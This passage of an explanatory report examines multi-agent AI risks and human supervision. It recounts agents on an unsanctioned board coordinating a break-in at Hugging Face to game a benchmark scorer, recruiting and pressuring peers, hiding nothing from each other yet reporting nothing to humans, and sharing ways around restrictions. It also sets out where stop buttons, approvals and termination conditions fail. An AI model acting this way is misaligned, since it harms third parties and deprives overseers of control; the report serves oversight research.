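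Doug and Mira also give the best example of agents protecting each other. A researcher separately asked each to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this in Mira's memory files, so the agreement may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

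Agreement between the two agents was less useful when they relied on the same evidence. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both rejected the false story and congratulated each other. Their agreement added confidence but no information, because they had checked the story by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes.

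Some attacks failed outright. In one, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a message with hidden instructions meant to make other agents reveal their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised them as an attack and refused to pass them on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is the most realistic of these cases, because no one had meant the agents to communicate. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

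OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that, contrary to their intention, this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. About 95% of the agents that took part in the later attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

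On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, within four hours they had a cheat that gave them the correct answer to any of their tasks. As far as the investigators could tell, submitting that answer would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper on the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. The agent that had started the board passed this belief on to its successor as a fact. Much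 of what the agents did next was meant to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

### What communication added

The board allowed one agent's discovery to change what hundreds of others were doing. On 9 July, the agent that founded the board asked whether anyone could get access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Another agent took up the request and, the next day, found a first way in. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a more serious weakness, which a second agent confirmed before posting the details. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

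The agents also divided the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others chose agents with little time left and recruited them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results but teach the group something about the scorer. When one recruit tried to delay, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and asked it to "please honor commit". The recruit's reasoning suggests that it agreed. Some of these experiments required more than one agent, because they produced information only after the run of the agent performing them had ended.

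Agents invented rules for vetoes and for who owned a shared file, and often followed them sensibly. But one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them answered.

Communication also let projects outlast the agents that began them. The board's founder was running out of time when a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator of the cheating research. After that, ending the founder's run would have done little to stop the project.

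Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Why did they join, and did any refuse?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. They had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 appeared to be acting on an assignment, and 21 appeared to want to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time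 to check the sorting in detail. Still, most agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack might be useful to them, and few seem to have been simply following orders.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It used the other agents' behaviour as part of its justification, much as some of the converts in the DeepMind study did.

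A few agents did hold back. One called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using its stolen access. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. Their restraint was selective, since both belonged to a group that was breaking into a company's servers.

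No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, and some saw no easy way to reach anyone.

The contrast with the DeepMind study, where 24 of 100 agents protested, is striking but hard to explain. The models were different, and DeepMind's agents had an explicit channel for complaints. The agents on OpenAI's board were also a small and unusual minority of those OpenAI had launched. Most had found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so a high rate of participation among them is weak evidence of how a typical agent would have behaved.

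The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the main coordinators identified in the analysis. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The details may not be fully reliable. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove material from the report, although the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. The records were also too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable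 than the accounts of what the agents were thinking.

### Did the exchange produce the harmful aim?

OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only into practice programs and only in a particular way. The impossible tasks then gave them a reason to cheat, and many had begun looking for ways to do so before they met any other agent. The attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had assigned, grew out of a suggestion on the board and became a shared project there.

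This case is the closest of the four to harmful drift. The agents' goal was still to get a passing score, but their conduct became far more harmful, as with in-context reward hacking. The board may have been essential to that change, but the investigation can't prove it. A fair comparison would require running the same agents on the same impossible tasks with no means of contact. One persistent agent might have attacked Hugging Face by itself, though probably not on this scale.

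The agents may also have learned this habit in training, before the exchange in July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions.

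Clark reports a similar incident. In mid-June, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki while working on a task that involved looking things up on the web. They pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Here too, the agents' aim came from the task, and communicating made it easier for them to cheat.

### From large groups to pairs

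A large group is much more likely than a pair to include an agent that finds a harmful shortcut. Suppose that each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding one. By the same arithmetic as for exposure, with agents in place of turns, the chance that at least one agent finds it is 63% for 100 agents and about 2% for two. Sharing also spreads the shortcut to more agents in a large group. Without communication, an average of one agent in the group of 100 would have the shortcut. If every discovery reached everyone, the average would be 63. In a pair, sharing raises the average only from 0.02 to about 0.04, and can at most double it.

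These made-up figures assume that every agent would use the shortcut, but the objectors in the DeepMind study did not use it. Two agents can also make as many attempts as a hundred if they run fifty times as long.

Two agents can't do some of what the large groups did. They can't recruit a stranger for a risky experiment, and neither can point to a crowd that is already cheating. A group can also work around an agent that objects, as the teams in Shen and colleagues' study did, but in a pair the other agent can do this only if it has the tools to act alone.

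Other effects carry over to pairs. A planted instruction can spread through a pair in one step, and it comes from the only partner the agent has been working with. Doug and Mira showed that a pair can share a useful warning, but also a bad way of checking a story. The cases of the vetoed email and the recruit that gave in to pressure took place on a crowded board, but both were mostly exchanges between two agents. The partner prevented a harmful step in the email case and argued for one in the recruit's case.

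If a developer ends a conversation but gives its notes to a new pair of agents with the same task, the new pair may carry on with whatever plan the old pair had. The new agents may see the written plan as more of an instruction than the agents that wrote it did.

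## How is a human supervisor placed in the conversation?

The program that carries messages between two chat agents runs outside both models and can hold, change or discard a message. To add a supervisor, a developer makes this program wait for a person's decision before it passes a message on. The developer doesn't need to tell the agents about the supervisor.

### A loop with a supervisor in it

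In the loop below, A and B are the two agents. Every message goes to the supervisor before it reaches the other agent or sets off a tool.

```
history = [task]
speaker, partner = A, B

for turn in 1 to 40:
    if supervisor has pressed stop: break

    message  = speaker(history)
    decision = supervisor(message)

    if decision is END:    break
    if decision is REJECT: continue
    if decision is EDIT:   message = supervisor's version

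    add message to history
    if decision is REDIRECT:
        add supervisor's instruction to history
    else:
        run any tool calls in message

    swap speaker and partner
```

The supervisor has five powers:

- **Approve:** the program passes the message on unchanged and runs any tool calls in it.
- **Edit:** the supervisor changes the message before the partner reads it.
- **Redirect:** the program keeps the message but holds back its tool calls, and adds an instruction that both agents will read.
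- **Reject:** the program discards the message, and the same agent writes another.
- **End:** the program leaves the loop and calls neither model again.

A rejection doesn't change the history, so the agent has no sign that anything went wrong and may well write a similar message again. Rejected messages count towards the limit of 40, so these repeats can't go on forever. A developer could also have the program give the agent a reason for the rejection.

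An edit may steer an agent more firmly, because the agent will later read the new text as its own words. In Jaipersaud and Creager's tests, a model nearly always acted in line with an answer the researchers had inserted into its transcript. Replacing a harmful proposal with a refusal might therefore steer the agent more than deleting the proposal would.

In this loop, the line that runs the tools comes after the supervisor's step, so no tool runs until the supervisor has dealt with the message. In many real systems, an agent uses its tools during its turn and sends its message afterwards, so a supervisor who only reads messages learns about actions after they have happened.

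### CAMEL's critic

Li and colleagues gave CAMEL an optional critic, either a person or a model, who chooses between messages instead of judging a single one. The agent whose turn it is writes several proposals. The critic picks one and explains the choice, and only that proposal goes into the conversation. The other agent then writes several possible replies, and the critic chooses again.

The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. Three proposals per turn over ten turns allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different conversations, and the critic's choices produce one of them. In CAMEL, the critic chooses based on a person's preferences or criteria in the critic's prompt, rather than a calculated score for each branch.

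In the researchers' example, a postdoc and a PhD student plan a research proposal on the ethics of language models, and a professor acts as the critic. Models play all three roles. The postdoc's three openings differ only in whether they start with the current state of the models, background research or the risk of discrimination. The professor chooses background research because it gives the discussion more structure.

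The critic has much more control when the proposals really differ. Suppose each of the three has a 30% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A critic who picks a harmless proposal whenever there is one cuts the risk from 30% to 2.7%, the chance that all three are harmful. But if the partner has just asked for something harmful, each proposal might have a 95% chance of being harmful, and all three would be harmful about 86% of the time.

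In that case a model critic must still pick a proposal, because its prompt includes the line "You always have to choose an option from the proposals." A person in the same position could at least close the program. The criterion in the professor example was only to improve performance on the task, with no mention of harm. Even with better criteria, a critic running on the same model as the agents might share their blind spots, as the chief executive agent did in Project Vend.

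### Endings that need no person

CAMEL also has five termination conditions, which the program applies by itself.

| Termination condition | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The AI user gives no instruction for three rounds | Talk that no longer directs any work, such as repeated thanks |
| The assistant gives an instruction | Role flipping |
| The AI user writes the end-of-task word | Goodbyes after the task is finished |
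| Either agent reaches the token limit | A history too long for the model to read |
| The conversation reaches 40 messages | Any other endless exchange, and its cost |

The last condition is there mostly to save money. The program sends the whole history to a model before every message, so if each message has $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words), a conversation of $n$ messages makes the models read about

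$$m\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens of earlier messages. With 40 messages that is $780m$, and with 80 it is $3{,}160m$, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the cost. Li and colleagues wanted the limit in case the other conditions failed. Two agents exchanging "thank you" and "welcome" after a finished task could otherwise make thousands of calls to the model and run up a bill of hundreds of dollars.

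Few conversations reached 40 messages. In the dataset of programming tasks, most ended at the token limit because replies containing code are long.

None of the five conditions checks whether the content is harmful. Two agents could use all 40 messages to plan a crime if they followed the correct format and each kept to its role. The "Bad Mind" conversation ended only because it reached its length limit.

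### AutoGen's three modes

AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft for building systems of several agents, originally made human input a setting on each agent. A person sits in front of the agent's automatic reply. When a message arrives for the agent, the person can let the agent answer it or write the answer instead. The setting has three values:

- **NEVER:** the program doesn't ask for human input, so only a termination condition ends the conversation.
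- **TERMINATE:** the program asks for input only when a termination condition applies. If the person replies, the conversation continues and the count of automatic replies starts again from zero. This is the default.
- **ALWAYS:** the program asks for input at every message the agent receives. The person can skip, write a reply or end the conversation. The program ignores its usual limit on consecutive automatic replies.

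AutoGen's documentation demonstrates these modes with a guessing game, in which one agent is given the number 53 and another tries to guess it. In NEVER mode, the second agent guesses it on the seventh try, and the program ends the game because it detects "53" in the message. In TERMINATE mode, with a limit of one automatic reply, a person can step in after each reply. When the agent guesses 75, the person types "It is too high my friend", and the agent guesses 60 next, with no sign of having noticed a different speaker.

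The name TERMINATE is a little misleading, since in this mode the program asks the person a question when a termination condition is met. Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* warns about this. A developer can limit the number of turns or automatic replies, or have the program look for a word such as "TERMINATE" in a message, but these conditions are sure to end the conversation directly only in NEVER mode.

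ALWAYS mode is the closest to the loop above, but it has some gaps. The person sees a message before the agent answers it, but if they skip, the agent's answer goes straight to its partner. To hold messages in both directions, a developer has to set both agents to ALWAYS. There is also no option to send a message back for its author to rewrite.

### Later versions of AutoGen

Microsoft's *Termination*, a guide to a later version, lists eleven built-in termination conditions. Some set limits on messages, tokens or time, and one lets a stop button end the conversation from outside. Developers can combine them, for example to stop after ten messages or when a critic agent writes "APPROVE", whichever comes first.

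The program checks these conditions once after each agent responds, even if the response included several steps. One condition ends the conversation when an agent uses a particular tool, but by then the tool has already run. This works well when the tool signals that a poem is finished, but it would not prevent a payment.

The later version can also include a person in the team like another agent. Microsoft explains that the team then waits until the person answers, and that nobody can save or resume its work in the meantime. Microsoft therefore recommends this only for quick decisions, such as clicking a button to approve something. If the agents speak in a fixed order, the person has a regular turn. In other teams, a selector chooses who speaks next, so if the selector is a model, the model determines when the supervisor can speak.

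For slower decisions, the developer can end the run after a fixed number of turns, collect the person's feedback and start a new run with the same history. If the limit is one turn, the person reviews every message. An agent can also hand the conversation to a person, but only if it recognises that it needs help. In Microsoft's example, an agent that can't look up the weather in New York asks the user.

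### Approval in the current framework

The community now maintains AutoGen, and its project page directs new projects to Microsoft Agent Framework, where a developer can mark individual tools as needing approval. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that when an agent tries to use a marked tool, its run ends with a request for approval instead of an answer. The request contains the tool's name and the proposed inputs. The developer's program shows the request to a person and starts another run with their answer. The tool runs only if the person approves.

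In Microsoft's example, an agent needs approval to get a detailed forecast but not to check the basic weather. According to a comment in the code, the basic weather tool skips approval only to keep the sample short, and developers should require it in production.

The supervisor can only approve or reject such a request. A developer who wants the supervisor to be able to edit or redirect has to build that separately. But according to Microsoft, the framework's workflows can also ask a person a question and wait for the reply.

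Microsoft (2026) calls the pause for approval an "interrupt". The agent, rather than a person, triggers this pause by calling a tool marked as needing approval, so two agents that never call such a tool can talk indefinitely without triggering it.

According to Microsoft, the framework can also save a workflow at a checkpoint and resume it after the decision. This improves on the older arrangement, in which the team could not save its work while it waited. The supervisor can now take an hour to check something if necessary.

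### One plan, four schedules

The supervisor can check the conversation when an agent requests approval, read every message, read the transcript at intervals, or wait for an alarm. A made-up example shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose CAMEL's stock trader and programmer build their trading bot with real tools, including a brokerage account and a social media account. The trader takes the odd turns and the programmer takes the even ones. Nothing goes wrong for eleven turns. Then:

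- **Turn 12:** the programmer suggests buying shares in a small company, posting false good news about it and selling when the price rises.
- **Turn 13:** the trader likes the idea and asks for the code.
- **Turn 14:** the programmer writes the code and tests it without posting anything.
- **Turn 16:** the programmer buys 500 shares.
- **Turn 18:** the programmer publishes 50 posts.
- **Turn 20:** the programmer sells the shares at a profit and reports the sale.

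This is market manipulation, which is illegal in most countries. A supervisor who reviews every message sees the plan at turn 12, before the trader has read it and before anyone has bought or posted anything. But the supervisor has to make up to 40 decisions in a full conversation, and the conversation can move no faster than the supervisor reads. Catching the plan also depends on the supervisor still paying attention at turn 12.

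If the supervisor reviews only consequential actions, someone has to decide which actions count. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists payments, deletions and external communications as operations that need oversight. With that list, the supervisor gets the first request about the plan at turn 16. The request contains the name of the order tool, the company and the number 500, and looks like an ordinary purchase for a trading bot. A supervisor who sees only the request would probably approve it.

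The next request, at turn 18, contains the text of a post praising the company. This should look odd to the supervisor, because the bot is only supposed to read social media. The bot already owns the shares, but the supervisor can still prevent the posts. Showing the last few messages beside each request would help even more, because the supervisor would have seen the plan before approving the purchase.

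A single approval can also cover far more than it seems to. CAMEL's original bot repeats its check every sixty seconds, so a supervisor who approves its launch has allowed 1,440 checks a day, and later trades may never trigger another request for approval.

With a review every ten turns, the supervisor reads the transcript after turns 10 and 20. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any turn, the average wait for a review every $k$ turns is

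$$\frac{k-1}{2}$$

turns, or 4.5 turns when $k$ is ten. Here the wait is eight turns. In one of Microsoft's examples, two agents wrote a short message each in 3.34 seconds, and at that pace eight turns take about 13 seconds. Turns that involve writing and testing code would take longer, but the pair could still finish the whole scheme between two reviews. The supervisor makes only four reviews in 40 turns, and this one comes after the sale.

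An alarm calls the supervisor when something crosses a limit that the developer set in advance. Suppose it goes off when the account publishes its tenth post within an hour, and the program immediately pauses the agents. By the time the supervisor sees the alert and the transcript, the shares have been bought and ten posts are public. Without the pause, the other 40 posts could appear while the supervisor was reading. An alarm triggered by suspicious wording might have gone off at turn 12, but probably not if the programmer had called the plan "community engagement".

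For each schedule, the table shows what each power can still change by the time the supervisor has a good chance of recognising the scheme.

| Power | Every message (turn 12) | Consequential actions (turn 18, before posting) | Alarm (turn 18, after ten posts) | Every ten turns (after turn 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The plan reaches the trader | Posting begins | Posting resumes | The agents may pick another company |
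| Edit | The trader never reads the plan | Not available with a yes-or-no request | Can alter or remove the remaining posts | Changes only the report of the sale |
| Redirect | The trader reads the plan with an instruction to drop it | The agents get a new task but still have the plan and code | The agents can delete the ten posts | The agents can delete the posts, but people may have lost money |
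| Reject | The programmer has to answer again | No posts, but the bot keeps the shares | Blocks the remaining posts | Removes only the report of the sale |
| End | Nothing has left the conversation | No posts, but the bot keeps the shares | Ten posts stay public | Prevents only a repeat |

If a pair of agents has a few dangerous tools, the best starting point is probably to require the supervisor's approval before consequential actions. The supervisor can then stop a harmful action before it happens, without having to read everything. Periodic reviews can catch problems that no single request reveals. If the agents only exchange text, they take no consequential actions themselves, so occasional reviews may be enough until somebody wants to use the result.

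### Steering is different from halting

Editing, redirecting and rejecting steer the agents by changing the text they read next, so the result depends on how the models respond to it. Ending the conversation halts the agents regardless of how the models would respond.

Steering makes sense when the work is worth saving. In Project Vend, a single explanation sometimes made the agents drop a bad plan. If the programmer in the example simply didn't know the law, one instruction at turn 12 might save eleven turns of good work.

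But an instruction's effect can wear off, as it did for some of the reminders in Dongre and colleagues' experiments. The original plan also stays in the conversation history after a redirection, and either agent may return to it.

A supervisor can halt the agents knowing only that something is wrong, but to steer them well, the supervisor must also know what they should do instead. Halting can discard a lot of unfinished work, so a supervisor may be tempted to try one more instruction first. That is reasonable at turn 12, but at turn 18 each further attempt could give the agents time to publish more posts.

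### Why a message saying "stop" is not enough

A supervisor who types "stop now" into the conversation redirects it but doesn't end it. The program adds the message to the history and calls the next agent for a reply. Even if that agent agrees to stop, its partner still has to reply. This is how CAMEL's agents and Claude Mythos Preview ended up exchanging endless goodbyes.

An agent might also decide that its task is more important than the request, or mistake the request for a suggestion from its partner. If it is making a series of tool calls, it may not read the request until they are finished.

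A stop in the outer program has none of these weaknesses. Once the program leaves the loop, it sends no more text to either model. A model does nothing between calls, so neither agent can object or finish one last step. However, a trading bot the agents have already launched elsewhere could keep running.

Stop words fall between a request and an enforced stop, because a message triggers the stop but the program carries it out. In one of Microsoft's examples, a person is supposed to finish a poetry task by typing "APPROVE". The program looks for the word in any message, so the task could also end if the assistant wrote it under its own poem or the person typed "I can't APPROVE this".

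Stops from outside the conversation also vary in speed. In the later version of AutoGen, the condition for stop buttons takes effect only after the current agent has responded. If the supervisor pressed such a button after the third post in turn 18, the programmer could still publish the other 47. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes a second method that kills the task immediately but may leave the team in an inconsistent state. For example, an order might go through without being recorded in the history, and an agent that resumed the work might place it again. This risk is a good reason to prefer the slower stop for routine use. In an emergency, the immediate stop is usually better, because preventing a duplicate order later is easier than taking back a public post.

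The same version has an experimental pause function that sends each agent an instruction to pause, but by default an agent does nothing in response. A supervisor whose pause button relied on this function could believe that the agents had stopped when they were still working.

Even an enforced limit can fail if something resets it. AutoGen's termination conditions reset after each run, and the next run continues with the same history. In one example, two agents writing a haiku stopped at their limit of three messages, then wrote three more when the developer restarted them. If another program restarted them automatically, the limit would hardly restrict them.

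Stubber's *GPT Chat Task (LLM Task)*, a guide to software for automated chats, describes two limits meant for bots that end up talking to each other. The first stops a chat at 200 messages, but clearing the old messages resets the count. The second stops it at 1,000 model calls, and clearing the messages doesn't reset that count. A developer can switch off either limit in the settings, so the limits are a safeguard only if the agents can't change those settings.

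## Can the supervisor notice trouble in time?

A supervisor must notice that a conversation has gone wrong before they can steer or end it. How long that takes depends on how often they check the conversation and how likely each check is to reveal the problem.

### How long trouble lasts

Suppose the supervisor reviews the conversation after every $k$-th turn, harmful conduct continues once it has begun, and each review catches it with probability $d$. The number of harmful turns by the first review ranges from one, if the trouble starts on the last turn before that review, to $k$, if it starts just after the previous one. The average over the $k$ possible starting turns is $(k+1)/2$, which is one more than the average wait for a review because it includes the turn on which the trouble starts.

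The first review may miss it. On average, $(1-d)/d$ reviews fail before one succeeds, and each failure gives the agents another $k$ turns. The expected number of harmful turns is therefore

$$T = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{k(1-d)}{d}$$

A supervisor who reviews the conversation every ten turns, with a 50% chance of catching the problem at each review, takes an average of 15.5 turns to notice it. That includes 5.5 turns until the first review and 10 more because the supervisor may miss it. If a turn takes five seconds, the total is about 78 seconds. A supervisor who reads every message, with a 90% chance of catching the problem each time, takes an average of 1.1 turns.

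| Expected harmful turns | $d = 0.9$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every turn | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Review every 5 turns | 3.6 | 8 | 48 |
| Review every 10 turns | 6.6 | 15.5 | 95.5 |

Some problems last much longer than average. If the supervisor reviews a 40-turn conversation every ten turns, only three reviews come after a problem that starts at turn 12. With $d = 0.5$, the supervisor has a one in eight chance of missing it in all three.

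### Gradual drift and other complications

The formula treats $d$ as a constant, an assumption that is weakest when drift is gradual. Suppose the distance from the goal grows by 5% a turn, as in the toy model, and the supervisor can't tell that anything is wrong until the distance has tripled. The drift runs for about 23 turns even if the supervisor reads every one. Reading everything might make the drift harder to see, since someone who looks once in ten turns sees a jump of 63% instead of ten small steps. Either supervisor would probably do better by comparing the conversation with the original task instead of with the last message they read.

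The formula also assumes that a problem missed once is no harder to catch the next time, but some problems are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of all problems have $d = 0.9$ and half have $d = 0.1$. The average is still 0.5, but with a review every ten turns, the expected delay rises from 15.5 turns to about 51. The hard cases account for nearly all of that delay.

Some harmful acts are over before the supervisor reviews them. If the trouble is a single payment, the supervisor can only discover later that the money has gone. The formula also leaves out any turns the agents take while the supervisor reads.

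### Do supervisors look at what they approve?

The largest body of data on real supervisors comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files, but users could switch this off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of work steps, up from about 5%.

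Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but an interruption may just add a detail the user forgot, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more harm. Experienced users also give up the chance to stop an action before it happens.

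Supervisors who do get approval requests accept nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove this, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would still approve 99.9% of commands.

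Other figures point more clearly to fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

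To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

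If a supervisor reviews every turn but has only a 5% chance of catching the problem each time, the formula gives a delay of 20 turns. For a supervisor who reviews every tenth turn with a 50% chance of catching it, the delay is 15.5 turns. Fewer but better reviews can therefore catch a problem sooner than constant ones, provided that it lasts until the next review.

The testers were hired and had nothing of their own to lose, and people who knew the project might have done better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so an independent repeat would be useful. But a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous should be easier to spot than gradual drift.

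### Do they see the problem when they look?

A supervisor who reads carefully can still accept something wrong because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A supervisor makes an error of commission by approving a payment because the agent called it routine, and an error of omission by skipping the transcript because no alarm went off.

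Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than the one in the experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the effect may differ in size in a clinic.

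Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Some got sound advice from a language model, and the others got advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. They were free to ignore it. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the errors. Neither group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from sound advice raising scores.

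Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that, on easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong, West Point cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 7%, which covers all assessments, including those with good advice. Clearly, no single value of $d$ applies to every supervisor.

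### Experiments with agents

Reviewing an agent's work differs from taking its advice, because the agent has usually produced something that looks complete. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

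The reviewers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the misses, and included a larger share of time without typing. A log of clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor measure of supervision. More frequent users of AI agents did no better, but advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

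A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task on which the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, the true difference could be much smaller. If it holds up, slow drift in a pair of agents would be harder to notice, because a long series of normal turns lowers the supervisor's guard.

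In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of this overreach. That is far more than Anthropic's testers caught, perhaps because the descriptions were in plain language, the session was short and more than a third of the actions were suspect. The measure is also debatable, because it counts a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved the call, which many travellers would welcome.

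Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. Their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually. The rules themselves were seldom the cause, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The group with standing rules felt about as much in control as the other participants did.

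Better displays give supervisors only limited help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people who reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. The last study tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the new display (Hedges' $g = -0.65$, a difference measured in standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and they became more confident in the answers whose errors they had missed (0.85). Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

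None of these experiments involved two agents in conversation. A second agent that agrees with the first might make a bad plan look better checked than it is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most of the research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Supervisors who are responsible for the outcome may well be more careful than participants in such tasks.

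### False alarms

A supervisor who worries about missing trouble could stop the agents at the first sign of it. But harmful actions are presumably rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $m$ the share of harmful actions that the detector misses and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

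$$q = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

Anthropic reports that the automated check in Claude Code raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. If one action in a thousand were harmful, then among 100,000 actions the check would flag 83 of the 100 harmful ones, along with about 400 harmless ones. Only about one in six alarms would be real.

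The check has two stages. The first has a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and at that rate only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The second re-examines what the first flagged, which removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more harmful actions through.

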